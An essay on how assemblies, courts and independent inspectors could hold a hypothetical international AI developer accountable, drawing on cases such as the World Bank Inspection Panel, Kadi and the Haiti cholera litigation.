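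Campaigners have called for a UN Parliamentary Assembly since 2007. They would start with an advisory body, which the UN General Assembly could create without amending the UN Charter. It might later gain direct elections and stronger powers, much as the European Parliament did. The General Assembly has not created such a body. A UN parliamentary assembly could publicize complaints about an AI developer, but the developer would not have to respond unless its own charter required it to.

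### Control through national parliaments

Denmark's parliament can control its ministers in EU negotiations without an international assembly. Before important negotiations, a minister presents the government's position to the parliament's European Affairs Committee. The minister can proceed unless parties with a majority of seats in parliament object. Denmark often has minority governments, so a minister cannot assume the committee will agree.

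Any democratic member of an AI project could adopt this system on its own. It would connect voters more directly to the council, because their lawmakers could object before a vote instead of complaining afterwards. But Danish lawmakers control only Denmark's position, and other countries can outvote Denmark. Tight instructions also leave ministers less room to compromise.

Under MacAskill's plan, the same system would be most powerful in the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes. If Congress had to approve the American position on every major training run, it could block runs that needed American support. That might be a strong check on the developer, but it would give lawmakers elected by about 4% of the world's people more control than all the other parliaments combined.

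### Assemblies chosen by lot

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery instead of election. They hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. They don't need campaign money or a party's support, and lobbyists cannot know in advance whom to approach. But voters cannot remove them, and whoever chooses the question and the experts can influence the result.

The 2021 Global Assembly tested this method on the climate crisis. Its organizers drew 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a better chance. Local groups recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery selected 100 people from 49 countries who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and region. They met online and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, proposing among other things to make severe destruction of nature an international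 crime. This showed that a small group from very different countries could agree on a text, but governments had no duty to answer it.

Experiments with public deliberation on AI have had a narrower reach or a looser method. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on generative AI with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but Meta remained free to ignore the results. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) describes a smaller group that met for five weeks and recommended a permanent Global Citizens AI Assembly. Its members would serve for at most two or three years, propose solutions and monitor compliance with the law. The proposal gives little evidence of how such an assembly would perform.

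The next table compares what these bodies can do. The entry for the UN assembly describes its proposed first stage.

| Assembly | Dismiss the executive | Control money | Question officials | See secret files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Assembly | Yes, as a group | No formal role | High Authority had to reply | No special right |
| European Parliament | Yes, as a group | Jointly with governments | Yes, but cannot compel outsiders | Some |
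| Council of Europe's Assembly | No | Advice only | Yes, but cannot compel witnesses | No special right |
| UN Parliamentary Assembly | No | Advice only | Depends on its statute | Depends on its statute |
| Danish parliament | Its own government only | Denmark's contribution | Danish ministers | What ministers share |
| 2021 Global Assembly | No | No | Invited experts only | No |

### Who would get the seats?

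The world's countries differ far more in population than the EU's do. If a world parliament had 720 seats, like the European Parliament, and allocated them strictly by population, each seat would represent about 11 million people. India and China would each get well over 100 seats and the United States about 30, while roughly half of all countries would be too small to get a seat. Giving every country the same number of seats would instead leave people in large countries greatly underrepresented.

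A common compromise is to give larger countries more seats but fewer per person. The Common Assembly did this, with 18 seats for Germany and four for Luxembourg. In 1946 the mathematician and geneticist Lionel Penrose suggested a more principled rule, under which votes rise with the square root of population. India has a little over four times as many people as the United States, so it would have about twice as many votes. Penrose's reasoning assumes that each country votes as a bloc, so it suits an assembly of national delegations better than one with international parties.

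A lottery avoids bargaining over seats, but only a large one would include most countries. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's people, so a simple random draw of 100 people would include no Canadians about 61% of the time, while a draw of 1,000 would leave them out less than 1% of the time. National mandates need no new seats, but they carry over any inequality in the council's votes.

### Members who cannot speak freely

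Parliamentarians from dictatorships usually represent their governments. This would weaken a UN assembly and any AI assembly with worldwide membership. National mandates would not help people in such countries either, because their parliaments would approve whatever their governments wanted.

The Council of Europe has found it hard to set conditions for membership. Its Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and the Assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019. In 2018, an independent investigation found strong suspicions that some Assembly members had acted corruptly in favor of Azerbaijan. An AI assembly would therefore need strict rules on gifts and a budget that no single country could disrupt.

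A lottery would let some ordinary people from authoritarian countries take part, but their governments could threaten them or their families. Anonymous membership might protect them, though outsiders would then find it harder to see who was influencing the assembly.

One safeguard is to give some powers to a minority of members. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can require it to set up a committee of inquiry. With a similar rule, members from free countries could investigate an AI developer even if most of the assembly had instructions to protect it. Authoritarian governments might use the rule to demand pointless inquiries, but these would do less harm than a successful cover-up.

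### Who would explain the technology?

Most lawmakers and most people chosen by lot could not tell whether a safety test was adequate. They would depend on experts, who may disagree. Some members of the group in Peace Magazine wanted developers to publish their model weights, while others said Geoffrey Hinton had convinced them that the dangers were too great. Those he convinced may have judged his argument well, but a less reliable expert might also have persuaded them.

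The US Congress had its own advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports between 1972 and 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. An AI assembly could have a similar office with a right to run its own tests on the developer's models. The office could also serve national parliaments, since few could afford such expertise alone.

The Santer case offers a model for choosing these experts. The Commission shared the cost of the expert committee, but Parliament controlled its membership and remit. Outside experts were still open to suspicion, and the EUI reports that many people saw the decision to blame the whole Commission as a French maneuver to shield Cresson. An AI developer could similarly pay for the assembly's technical office without choosing its staff or its questions. The charter would also have to protect the office's budget from the assembly,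 because a majority of members might not want those questions answered.

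## Could courts restrain it?

Councils and assemblies decide by vote, so the losing side has to persuade some of the majority to change a decision. A court can rule for a single claimant against everyone else if the law supports the claim. It can also order an organization to hand over documents and, if it has the power of judicial review, annul decisions it finds unlawful.

International organizations rarely face a court that can restrain them. Someone who wants to challenge one has to find a court that can hear the case, show that she has standing (the right to bring it), and overcome the organization's immunity from suit in national courts. Many claimants fail at one of these stages, so no judge considers whether the organization did anything wrong.

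### The International Court of Justice

The best-known international court, the International Court of Justice, could do little about an AI developer under its present rules. Only states can be parties to its disputes, though certain international organs and agencies can ask it for advisory opinions, as the court's *Handbook* (2019) explains. Canada could sue another member of an AI project for breaking the treaty, if both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction, but it could not sue the project itself. A Canadian citizen could not sue anyone there. Advisory opinions bind nobody unless a treaty makes them binding, as a 1946 convention does for disputes between the UN and its members about the UN's immunities.

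Even so, an advisory opinion once led an organization to reverse a decision by its members. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, had a safety committee of 14 countries. Its founding treaty reserved at least eight seats for "the largest ship-owning nations". When the members elected the committee in January 1959, Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but neither got a seat. Foreigners owned many of the ships that flew the two countries' flags, and some governments argued that such ships should not count. These governments also claimed that IMCO's Assembly had discretion to decide which countries qualified.

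The judges rejected both arguments by nine votes to five, according to the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960). They reasoned that the guarantee of eight seats would fail if the Assembly could pick the largest ship-owning nations without an objective test, and that registered tonnage was the most practical test. The Assembly then dissolved the committee and elected a new one.

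Two years later the same court was far more deferential. The Soviet Union had refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo, and France had refused to pay for the one in the Congo. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the judges decided, again by nine to five, that these costs were expenses of the organization. The court held in its full opinion (International Court of Justice, 1962) that when the UN takes action that seems appropriate for one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires", meaning not beyond its powers. It added that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its own acts are valid. The drafters of the UN Charter had rejected proposals to give the court the final word on what the Charter meant, so each organ must determine its own jurisdiction, at least at first. Even if the wrong organ had acted,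 the UN might still have owed the money.

The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. In 1964 the General Assembly held most of a session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether countries in arrears had lost their right to vote.

The wording of the treaties probably explains much of the difference between the two opinions. Judges could look up tonnage, but the UN's purposes are so broad that almost any action serves one of them. The founders of an AI developer can choose which kind of rule to write. Requiring a two-thirds vote for training runs above a stated amount of computing power would give judges something to measure, while a duty to develop AI for the good of humanity would be close to unenforceable. The founders could also reverse the presumption for the most dangerous decisions, so that the developer had to prove it had authority to act.

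Liberia was also somewhat lucky to get a hearing. IMCO's Assembly had just outvoted it but still agreed to ask the International Court of Justice for its view, in a resolution reproduced in the court's full opinion. A council that had something to hide about its AI could decline to ask for a court's opinion.

### Immunity from national courts

Immunity is sensible because if one country's judges could order an organization to stop work, that country could control something that belongs to all the members. An AI developer would have a particularly good claim to immunity, since a judge who took orders from the host government might demand the model weights. But immunity also leaves people harmed by the organization with no court to hear their claims, unless its founders provide one.

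The leading European case began with two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy. From 1977 they worked at the European Space Agency's operations center in Darmstadt, Germany, through a series of outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they claimed in a German labor court that they had become the agency's employees under German law. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts upheld the claim. The two men then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court.

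In 1999, after about eight years of litigation, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled against Waite and Kennedy, who got nothing. The court held that a material factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. They could have gone to the European Space Agency's independent Appeals Board or sued the companies that had hired them out.

A duty to waive immunity does little to restrain an organization that decides for itself when the duty applies. The agency's treaty required its council to waive immunity whenever relying on it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. The council considered the men's request for a waiver in December 1992 and refused it.

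The test of alternative means sometimes helps a claimant. In 2017 OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, dismissed an internal auditor at its Vienna headquarters. The auditor could appeal only to the secretary general, who had made the decision. The Austrian Constitutional Court ruled in 2022 that OPEC's immunity in such disputes was unconstitutional. Janig (2024), in *X v. OPEC*, calls this one of only a few successful European challenges of this kind. The litigation had already led OPEC to revise its statute and create a new complaints procedure, but outsiders cannot tell how good the procedure is because OPEC's staff rules are secret. Austria is not a member of OPEC, and a court in a member state might be less willing to go this far.

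The same test has not helped people with claims against the UN. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. A lightly armed Dutch battalion was supposed to protect the town. In 2007 ten women and an association representing 6,000 survivors sued the UN and the Netherlands, according to the International Crimes Database's *Mothers of Srebrenica et al v. State of The Netherlands*. The Dutch courts held that the UN had absolute immunity.

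The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), according to the registry's summary. The judges agreed that the survivors had no other way to pursue a claim against the UN, but did not think this overrode its immunity. They were unwilling to let national courts interfere with peacekeeping operations that the Security Council had authorized, even when the claim concerned genocide.

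The survivors did win some compensation from the Netherlands, because the Dutch state took effective control of the battalion once the evacuation of refugees began. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019), the battalion failed to offer about 350 men the choice to stay in its compound. The judges estimated that staying would have given the men a 10% chance of escape, so they made the state pay 10% of the damages. Detektor (2024) reports that widows received €15,000 and other relatives €10,000. By July 2024, 17 years after the lawsuit began, a Dutch commission had made 2,337 payments for 611 victims.

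This suggests a partial way around immunity. If an AI developer works through member states or a private company, injured people may be able to sue whoever actually controlled the harmful act. The contractor in MacAskill's plan would have no automatic immunity, though the founders might grant it some. It could also argue that it had only followed the board's instructions.

Haiti's cholera victims had no such government to sue. In 2010 the UN moved peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was spreading, to a Haitian base that discharged raw sewage into a water source. Quimbee's *Georges v. United Nations* reports over 10,000 deaths in the epidemic that followed. The UN had promised in the 1946 convention to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes, but it rejected the victims' claims in 2013 without a hearing. They sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not claim immunity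 while breaking that promise.

Judge Paul Oetken dismissed the case in January 2015 because the UN had not expressly waived its immunity, as Opinio Juris' *SDNY Finds UN Immune in Haiti Cholera Case* (2015) reports. An appeals court upheld his decision in August 2016. Judge José Cabranes identified the main question as whether the UN had to provide a way of settling claims before it could enjoy immunity, and the court ruled that it did not. According to the Eastern District of New York's *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al*, claimants in a second lawsuit argued that this ruling was narrow and that the UN had waived its immunity by promising to accept liability for such damage, but they also lost.

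Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) disagrees that it was legally indefensible, since the UN had just won. But it argues that the UN should offer the victims some process now that it has preserved the principle. In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized to Haitians and announced a $400 million plan, but governments contributed only a small part of the money. The apology and the plan came from public pressure, and no court awarded the victims anything.

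Jam v. International Finance Corporation shows that claimants can defeat immunity and still lose. The corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Budha Ismail Jam and other local fishermen and farmers said the plant had ruined their water, air and fishing grounds, and sued the corporation in Washington in 2015. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled by seven to one that international organizations have only the same immunity in American courts as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activity in the United States. The case went back to the lower courts, which dismissed it because the harmful conduct had mainly taken place in India. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

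An AI developer might take decisions in one country, train its models in another and cause harm in a third, so injured people could easily have the same problem. The Supreme Court also pointed out that founders can write a different level of immunity into an organization's charter. The founders of an AI developer could therefore remove even the limited opening that Jam won, or provide a much better one.

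### The strongest existing model

The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which grew out of the coal and steel community's court, can annul binding acts of EU institutions. The institutions have no immunity before it. Whether claimants can sue depends on who they are, and they normally have two months to do so. They can argue that the institution lacked the power to act, ignored an essential procedure, broke the law or misused its powers.

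| Claimant | What the claimant must show to have standing |
|---|---|
| A member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission | Nothing |
| The Central Bank, the Court of Auditors or the Committee of the Regions | A need to protect its own powers |
| The addressee of the act | Nothing |
| Any other person or company | That the act concerns them directly and individually, or only directly if it is a non-legislative rule that takes effect without further measures |

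The rule for member states is valuable because it protects governments in the minority. Even if every other government has voted against it, a government can sue without the majority's permission, which Liberia had to ask for.

Individuals have a much harder time bringing a case. In 1961 Germany asked the European Commission to let it lower the customs duty on clementines from outside the Community, and the Commission refused. Plaumann, a Hamburg fruit importer, sued. The Court ruled in 1963 that a person can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it affects him because of attributes peculiar to him or circumstances that set him apart from everyone else. Since anyone could import clementines, Plaumann had no standing.

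Under the Plaumann test, the more people an act harms, the less likely it is that any of them can challenge it. In 2021 the Court used the test to turn away families from several countries who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. Most of a single AI developer's important decisions would affect people in this general way, so a court that copied the test would let almost nobody challenge them.

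People who lack standing to challenge an EU act directly in the EU courts can sometimes challenge it in a national court, which can then refer the question to the Court of Justice. The process usually takes more than a year. It works because national authorities carry out most EU law, so people have national decisions to challenge. If a global AI developer served its users directly, national judges might have nothing to review.

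### Delegated powers

EU judges have also limited how far a public body can delegate its decisions. The High Authority of the coal and steel community had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that subsidized imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, disputed the levy it had to pay under the scheme, and in 1958 the Court sided with the company. It held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise, but not wide discretion over policy, because that would transfer responsibility to people the treaty had not put in charge.

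The Court applied this principle less strictly in 2014. EU legislators had empowered a financial regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers bet that an asset's price will fall, and legislators feared they would make a crisis worse. The United Kingdom argued that ESMA had too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because the legislation set conditions for a ban, required ESMA to consult other authorities, and left its decisions open to judicial review.

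In MacAskill's plan, the board votes on constraints for the model specification, and presumably the contractor writes the rest. Under a rule like Meroni's, the contractor could settle technical details but would have to refer any real choice about whose instructions the system follows back to the board. A looser rule like the one in the ESMA case might be more practical, since the line between technical detail and policy is often unclear in AI training. But it would need the same conditions, including a court that could review what the contractor did.

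### Rights against the Security Council

In October 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets there, as the Council required. Nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because it violated his rights to defend himself, to effective judicial protection and to property. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes. The Commission sent him a short summary of reasons and kept him on the list. He sued again and won, and the Court of Justice confirmed the result in 2013.

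The Court could not annul the Security Council's decision. But in 2009, partly because of such lawsuits, the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, and it took Kadi off the list in 2012 after the ombudsperson reviewed his case. So a regional court can put pressure on a global body when that body needs the region's help to carry out its decisions. If an AI developer relied on member states to cut off a company's computing power, those states' courts could ask whether the company had received a fair hearing. They could do much less about anything the developer did with its own systems.

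### How much should judges defer to experts?

Cases about the European Central Bank are the closest comparison for a dispute about AI safety, because the judges had to review highly technical decisions. In September 2012 the bank announced that it might buy the government bonds of troubled eurozone countries, with no fixed limit. Peter Gauweiler, a German politician, and others complained to the German Constitutional Court that this was a disguised way to finance governments, which the EU treaties forbid. For the first time, the German judges referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the program in 2015. It held that the bank needed broad discretion for technical choices and complex forecasts, and it checked mainly for obvious errors and whether the bank had given adequate reasons.

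The German judges accepted that ruling but rejected the next one. In 2018, in a case that the businessman Heinrich Weiss and others had brought, the Court of Justice upheld a larger program of bond purchases, which eventually exceeded €2 trillion. In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers, because it had not properly examined whether the purchases were proportionate to their side effects, such as those on savers and house prices. The German court ordered Germany's central bank to stop taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank justified the program. The European Central Bank released documents through Germany's central bank, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

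The rebellion drew explanations from the bank that deferential review had not. But not every country's courts could have put this much pressure on the bank. And if national courts ignored the EU's Court of Justice whenever they disagreed with it, the EU would no longer have a shared body of law. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, many of whose judges owed their posts to the ruling party, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. Under an AI monopoly, a national court that told its government to stop cooperating might restart the AI race.

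The developer might not be able to reverse its mistakes, while the central bank can reverse many of its own. This is a reason for stricter review, but judges could also make serious mistakes if they replaced the engineers' view of a safety test with their own. They would be better able to check whether the developer had run every test its rules required, considered the evidence against release, and explained why it went ahead, though a bad decision could still pass such a review if it was well documented.

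### What a court for an AI developer would need

The charter should waive the developer's immunity before the project's own court and keep it everywhere else. People would then have a forum, but host countries would not gain control. The waiver should be automatic, because otherwise the developer's council could refuse it, as the space agency's council did. The waiver should also cover claims for damages. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an agency that would draft liability rules for AI developers and providers of computing power, but such rules would do little for people the joint laboratory injured if the laboratory were immune.

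Any member state should be able to sue on its own, and so should any non-member that the board has declared not to be in good standing. The court would need a more generous test for individuals than the Plaumann test, but it could not hear everyone. If one person in a million filed a case each year, it would receive over 8,000 cases a year, while the EU's General Court, which hears most direct actions by individuals, typically gets fewer than a thousand. One solution is to let anyone complain to an independent public advocate, who would combine similar complaints and bring the strongest to court. The advocate might become too friendly with the developer, so individuals should still be able to sue directly over a short list of serious wrongs, such as unlawful surveillance.

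Judges would also need technical help that did not come from the developer. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers a group of EU countries, has engineers and scientists who sit and vote as judges. Alternatively, technical assessors could advise the judges without voting. The judges would then remain responsible for the outcome, but they might simply follow advice they did not understand. Either way, there are few qualified people who have never worked for a frontier developer, and a monopoly would make them scarcer.

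A powerful member state could also disable the court by blocking appointments. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members left to hear appeals. To prevent this, judges on an AI court could stay in office until their successors arrived, and a neutral body could appoint those successors if governments missed a deadline.

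### Fast orders

None of the cases above moved as fast as an AI dispute might require, but courts can act quickly when they have to. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. Arizona executed him on the day of the order, and two years later the court ruled that the order had been binding.

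The EU's Court had more success in Poland's ancient Białowieża Forest. In July 2017 it took a week to order a temporary stop to logging there. Poland kept felling trees, claiming this was necessary for public safety. In November the Court threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day, and Poland soon complied.

The EU's Court grants such a temporary order only if the claimant presents a plausible case and shows that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. The judges then weigh the interests on both sides. An AI court could use the same test, with one judge always on duty. It should be more willing to pause a release than to order one, because a release may be impossible to undo. But governments might file weak cases to delay a model that helped their rivals, so a pause should expire after a few days unless a full panel renews it.

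### Secret evidence

A fair trial normally requires that both sides see the evidence, and a developer that could withhold anything it called sensitive would rarely lose a case. But its security flaws and training methods would not stay secret for long if it had to show them to every claimant.

Since 2016, the EU's General Court has had rules for material whose disclosure would harm the security of the EU or its members, or their international relations. The judges see the material and decide whether it is relevant and whether the secrecy is justified. They can give the other side a summary or a redacted version. If the material is essential, they can base their judgment on it, but only as far as strictly necessary, and they must take into account that one side has had no chance to answer it.

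However, nobody in the room challenges the secret evidence on behalf of the excluded side. The United Kingdom began using special advocates for this purpose after a 1997 law. These security-cleared lawyers read the secret material, argue that the excluded side should see more of it, and challenge the evidence that stays secret. Once they have read it, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent without permission, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only that person could give. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detained suspects must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively.

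An AI court could combine the two systems. The judges would decide what stays secret, a special advocate would contest it, and the claimant would always receive at least the gist. The advocate would need their own technical experts, because a lawyer alone might not spot a problem in a training log.

### Who would enforce the judgment?

Courts depend on other people to carry out their orders. The EU's Court can fine member states, but when it rules against an EU institution, it relies on that institution to obey. EU institutions generally do, partly because national officials and judges would refuse to apply a measure that the Court had annulled. A single AI developer would depend less on national officials, so a court overseeing it would need a more physical way to enforce its rulings.

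The charter could oblige host countries to disconnect a data center when the court ordered it. It could also make an unlawful release technically difficult by giving a court officer one of several digital keys that the developer would need to release a model. Directors who disobeyed could lose their posts and their personal immunity. These measures would be weakest against the country that hosts the most equipment, which in MacAskill's plan is the United States. The court therefore could not fully enforce a judgment that the American government was determined to resist. The other members would still learn from the judgment that the developer was breaking the law, and they could stop supplying chips.

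### A challenge to a secret change

Suppose an AI project's charter forbids loyalty to any one country and requires two-thirds of the council's votes to change the part of the model specification that covers loyalty. The director secretly adds a paragraph that makes the system steer users away from information that would embarrass the largest member's government. Canadian officials notice that the newest version avoids some questions the previous one answered. The case might then go as follows.

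| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Canada files a complaint with its test results and asks for urgent measures |
| Day 1 | The duty judge orders the developer to preserve the model weights, training logs and all versions of the specification |
| Day 3 | The developer replies that the change is a security measure and must stay secret; the court appoints a special advocate and two technical assessors |
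| Day 6 | In a closed hearing, the assessors compare both versions of the specification and test both versions of the model |
| Day 7 | A panel stops any wider release of the new version until judgment |
| Month 3 | The court holds a full hearing, partly in closed session |
| Month 4 | The court gives judgment and publishes as much of its reasoning as it safely can |

Canada has standing as a member state, even with only 2% of the votes. Its evidence is indirect, because the new version might avoid the questions for an innocent reason, such as a general rule against political gossip. But the difference between the two versions is enough for a plausible case. A mistaken pause would make users wait a few months for a better model, whereas millions of people may get slanted answers in the meantime if the court wrongly refuses to order one.

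The security claim could be partly true. Suppose the director made several changes at once, and one of them closed a loophole that let users get help making a pathogen. A court order to restore the old version everywhere would reopen the loophole, so on day 7 the panel stops only the wider release. The special advocate argues that the loophole justifies keeping only one paragraph secret. The judges agree, and tell Canada that another paragraph concerns how the system discusses a particular member state. Canada's lawyers now know enough to rely on the rule against loyalty.

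At the full hearing, the judges can start with the simplest question, which is whether the council voted on the change. It did not, so the director had no power to make the change. The judges should still decide whether the paragraph creates a forbidden loyalty, because if they ruled only on the missing vote, the largest member could later gather two-thirds of the votes and bring the paragraph back. The ban on such loyalties also needs protection from amendment, because under MacAskill's draft treaty two-thirds of the votes could delete it.

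The remedy is harder than in an ordinary case, because annulling the paragraph removes the text but does not change a model that the developer has already trained to follow it. The court therefore has to order the developer to withdraw or retrain that version, and have the assessors check the result with questions the developer has not seen. If hospitals already depend on the new version, the judges could let them use it for a few more weeks, much as the EU's Court left Kadi's assets frozen for a time. They would also have to ask whether the developer had used the new version to train a successor, which might have picked up the same bias.

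If the director ignored the judgment, the court's officer could withhold the release key and host countries could disconnect the servers. But the case began only because Canadian officials had an older version for comparison and happened to ask the right questions. If the director had changed the system's behavior only for a few selected users, Canada might never have noticed, and the court could not have acted without a complaint.

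## Could independent inspectors check it?

An inspector, unlike a court, would not have to wait for a complaint. An inspector with a standing right to read the developer's records and test its models might have found the secret change to the model specification before Canada noticed anything.

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually mean an agency that inspects states and companies. The IAEA is a poor model for inspecting the developer itself. The IAEA's member states appoint an outside auditor to examine its accounts and management, but no outside inspector is responsible for checking its conclusions about a country's nuclear program.

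Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared but missed a secret nuclear weapons program. States then negotiated an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, using its right under its agreement with the agency to reject individual inspectors.

### Five conditions of independence

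An inspector's independence depends on the answers to five questions:

- **Who appoints the inspector?** If the developer's director can choose, reject or reappoint inspectors, they have a reason to please the director.
- **Who pays?** A budget that the developer can cut is a threat even if nobody mentions it.
- **What may the inspector see?** Inspectors need to choose what they look at, including failed tests and internal messages.
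- **May the inspector publish?** If not, the people who receive the report can bury it.
- **Can the inspector stop anything?** An inspector who can only recommend depends on someone else to act.

Meeting one condition does little to make up for failing another. For example, a generously funded inspector who sees only selected files can report only on those files.

### A dam in India and the World Bank Inspection Panel

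In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam and canal project on the Narmada River. The reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people, and many of them protested for years that they had no adequate land to move to. In 1991 the Bank commissioned an independent review under Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. His team had access to the Bank's files and the right to publish.

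The Morse report, published in June 1992, found that India could not properly resettle everyone under the circumstances at the time, and that the Bank had not followed its own policies. It advised the Bank to step back from the project. That October, the Bank's board voted to continue if India met certain targets. Although the review changed what the Bank did, India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993 and eventually finished the dam without the Bank, so the villages were not saved.

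Campaigners and some members of the US Congress, which had to approve American contributions, wanted a permanent version of the review. In September 1993 the board created the Inspection Panel, which has three members. They serve one five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Two or more people in the borrowing country complain that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies.
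2. The Bank's management has 21 working days to reply.
3. The Panel visits if necessary and recommends whether to investigate. The board decides.
4. If the board agrees, the Panel investigates and reports its findings.
5. Management proposes remedies, and the board decides what to do.

The Panel cannot halt a project or award compensation. In its first 30 years it received well over 150 complaints and investigated only about a quarter of them. Many of the others were ineligible, or management dealt with the problem in some other way.

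The first complaint, about the Arun III dam in Nepal, helped persuade the Bank to withdraw in 1995. After that the board often refused or narrowed investigations. In a study of the Panel's first five years, Jonathan Fox (2000) described how borrowing governments resisted investigations, which they saw as an intrusion. In 1999 the board agreed to stop debating the merits of a complaint before allowing an investigation. *Demanding Accountability* (Clark, Fox and Treakle, 2003) found that some complainants won better compensation or changes to a project, but few got everything they needed. Critics accuse Bank staff of "panel-proofing", or producing paperwork to protect themselves from complaints.

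The Panel could work for an AI developer's visible harms, such as a data center that exhausts a town's water. It would work less well for a hidden loyalty or a skipped safety test, because the people affected might never know they had anything to complain about.

### Auditors and evaluators

Other international bodies have offices that can start work without a complaint. The table compares them with the Panel.

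| Office | Who appoints its head or members | Who pays | What it may see | Does it publish? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | The Bank's board | The Bank | Bank files and staff | Yes | No |
| IMF Independent Evaluation Office | The IMF's board | The IMF | Most internal documents | Yes, unless the board objects | No |
| UN Office of Internal Oversight Services | Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | The UN, including programs it audits | UN records and staff | Audits, but few investigations | No |
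| European Court of Auditors | EU governments, after consulting Parliament | The EU budget | Records needed for its audits | Yes | No |
| EU anti-fraud office | The Commission, after consulting Parliament and governments | The EU budget | Records and offices of EU bodies | Few case reports | No |

None of them can stop anything, so their influence depends on their access and on whether anyone acts on their reports.

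The IMF's own evaluators have criticized it harshly. In 2011 they blamed its failure to foresee the financial crisis partly on groupthink. But when they examined its loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal, they could not find some of the records on sensitive decisions, because staff had prepared many documents outside the usual channels. They reported this in 2016, six years after the first Greek loan. A right to see every file is less useful to inspectors if managers can avoid creating files.

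The main weakness at the UN was money. The US Government Accountability Office found that the head of the Oil-for-Food program could deny funds for internal audits, so some of the riskiest areas went unaudited. In 2010 Inga-Britt Ahlenius, the departing head of the UN oversight office, accused Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon of undermining her office, partly by blocking her choice of chief investigator. Ban's officials said she had not followed the appointment rules. Leaders can also remove an ethics body that investigates them, but may not need to if they control its hiring.

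The European Court of Auditors is more secure, because the EU treaties guarantee its position. But in 2016 it complained that the European Central Bank had withheld much of the information it needed to examine how the central bank supervised commercial banks. The two institutions agreed on better access in 2019. An AI developer would have stronger grounds for secrecy than the central bank, so the charter should settle such disputes in advance.

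The EU created its anti-fraud office in 1999, after the Santer Commission resigned. The office investigates independently but is formally part of the Commission, and it can only recommend that others prosecute or recover money. In 2019 the Court of Auditors found that fewer than half of its investigations led to a prosecution. Some of the other cases may have been weak, but an inspector who relies on prosecutors in many countries will get uneven results.

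### How leaders can bend a technical finding

Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2017, when the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital, a draft of the next edition ranked China 85th.

The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the Bank's board. It reported that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to improve China's position. Staff reconsidered the data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China finished 78th. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Georgieva, who by then ran the IMF, denied the findings about her. The IMF's board kept her on, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

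Staff made a few debatable choices about inputs, all of which favored China and each of which could pass for technical judgment. They didn't have to invent data such as a country's tax rate. An AI developer's director could similarly change the result of a failed safety test by asking engineers to reconsider the pass mark or drop questions as unrepresentative. An inspector who received only the final score would see nothing wrong.

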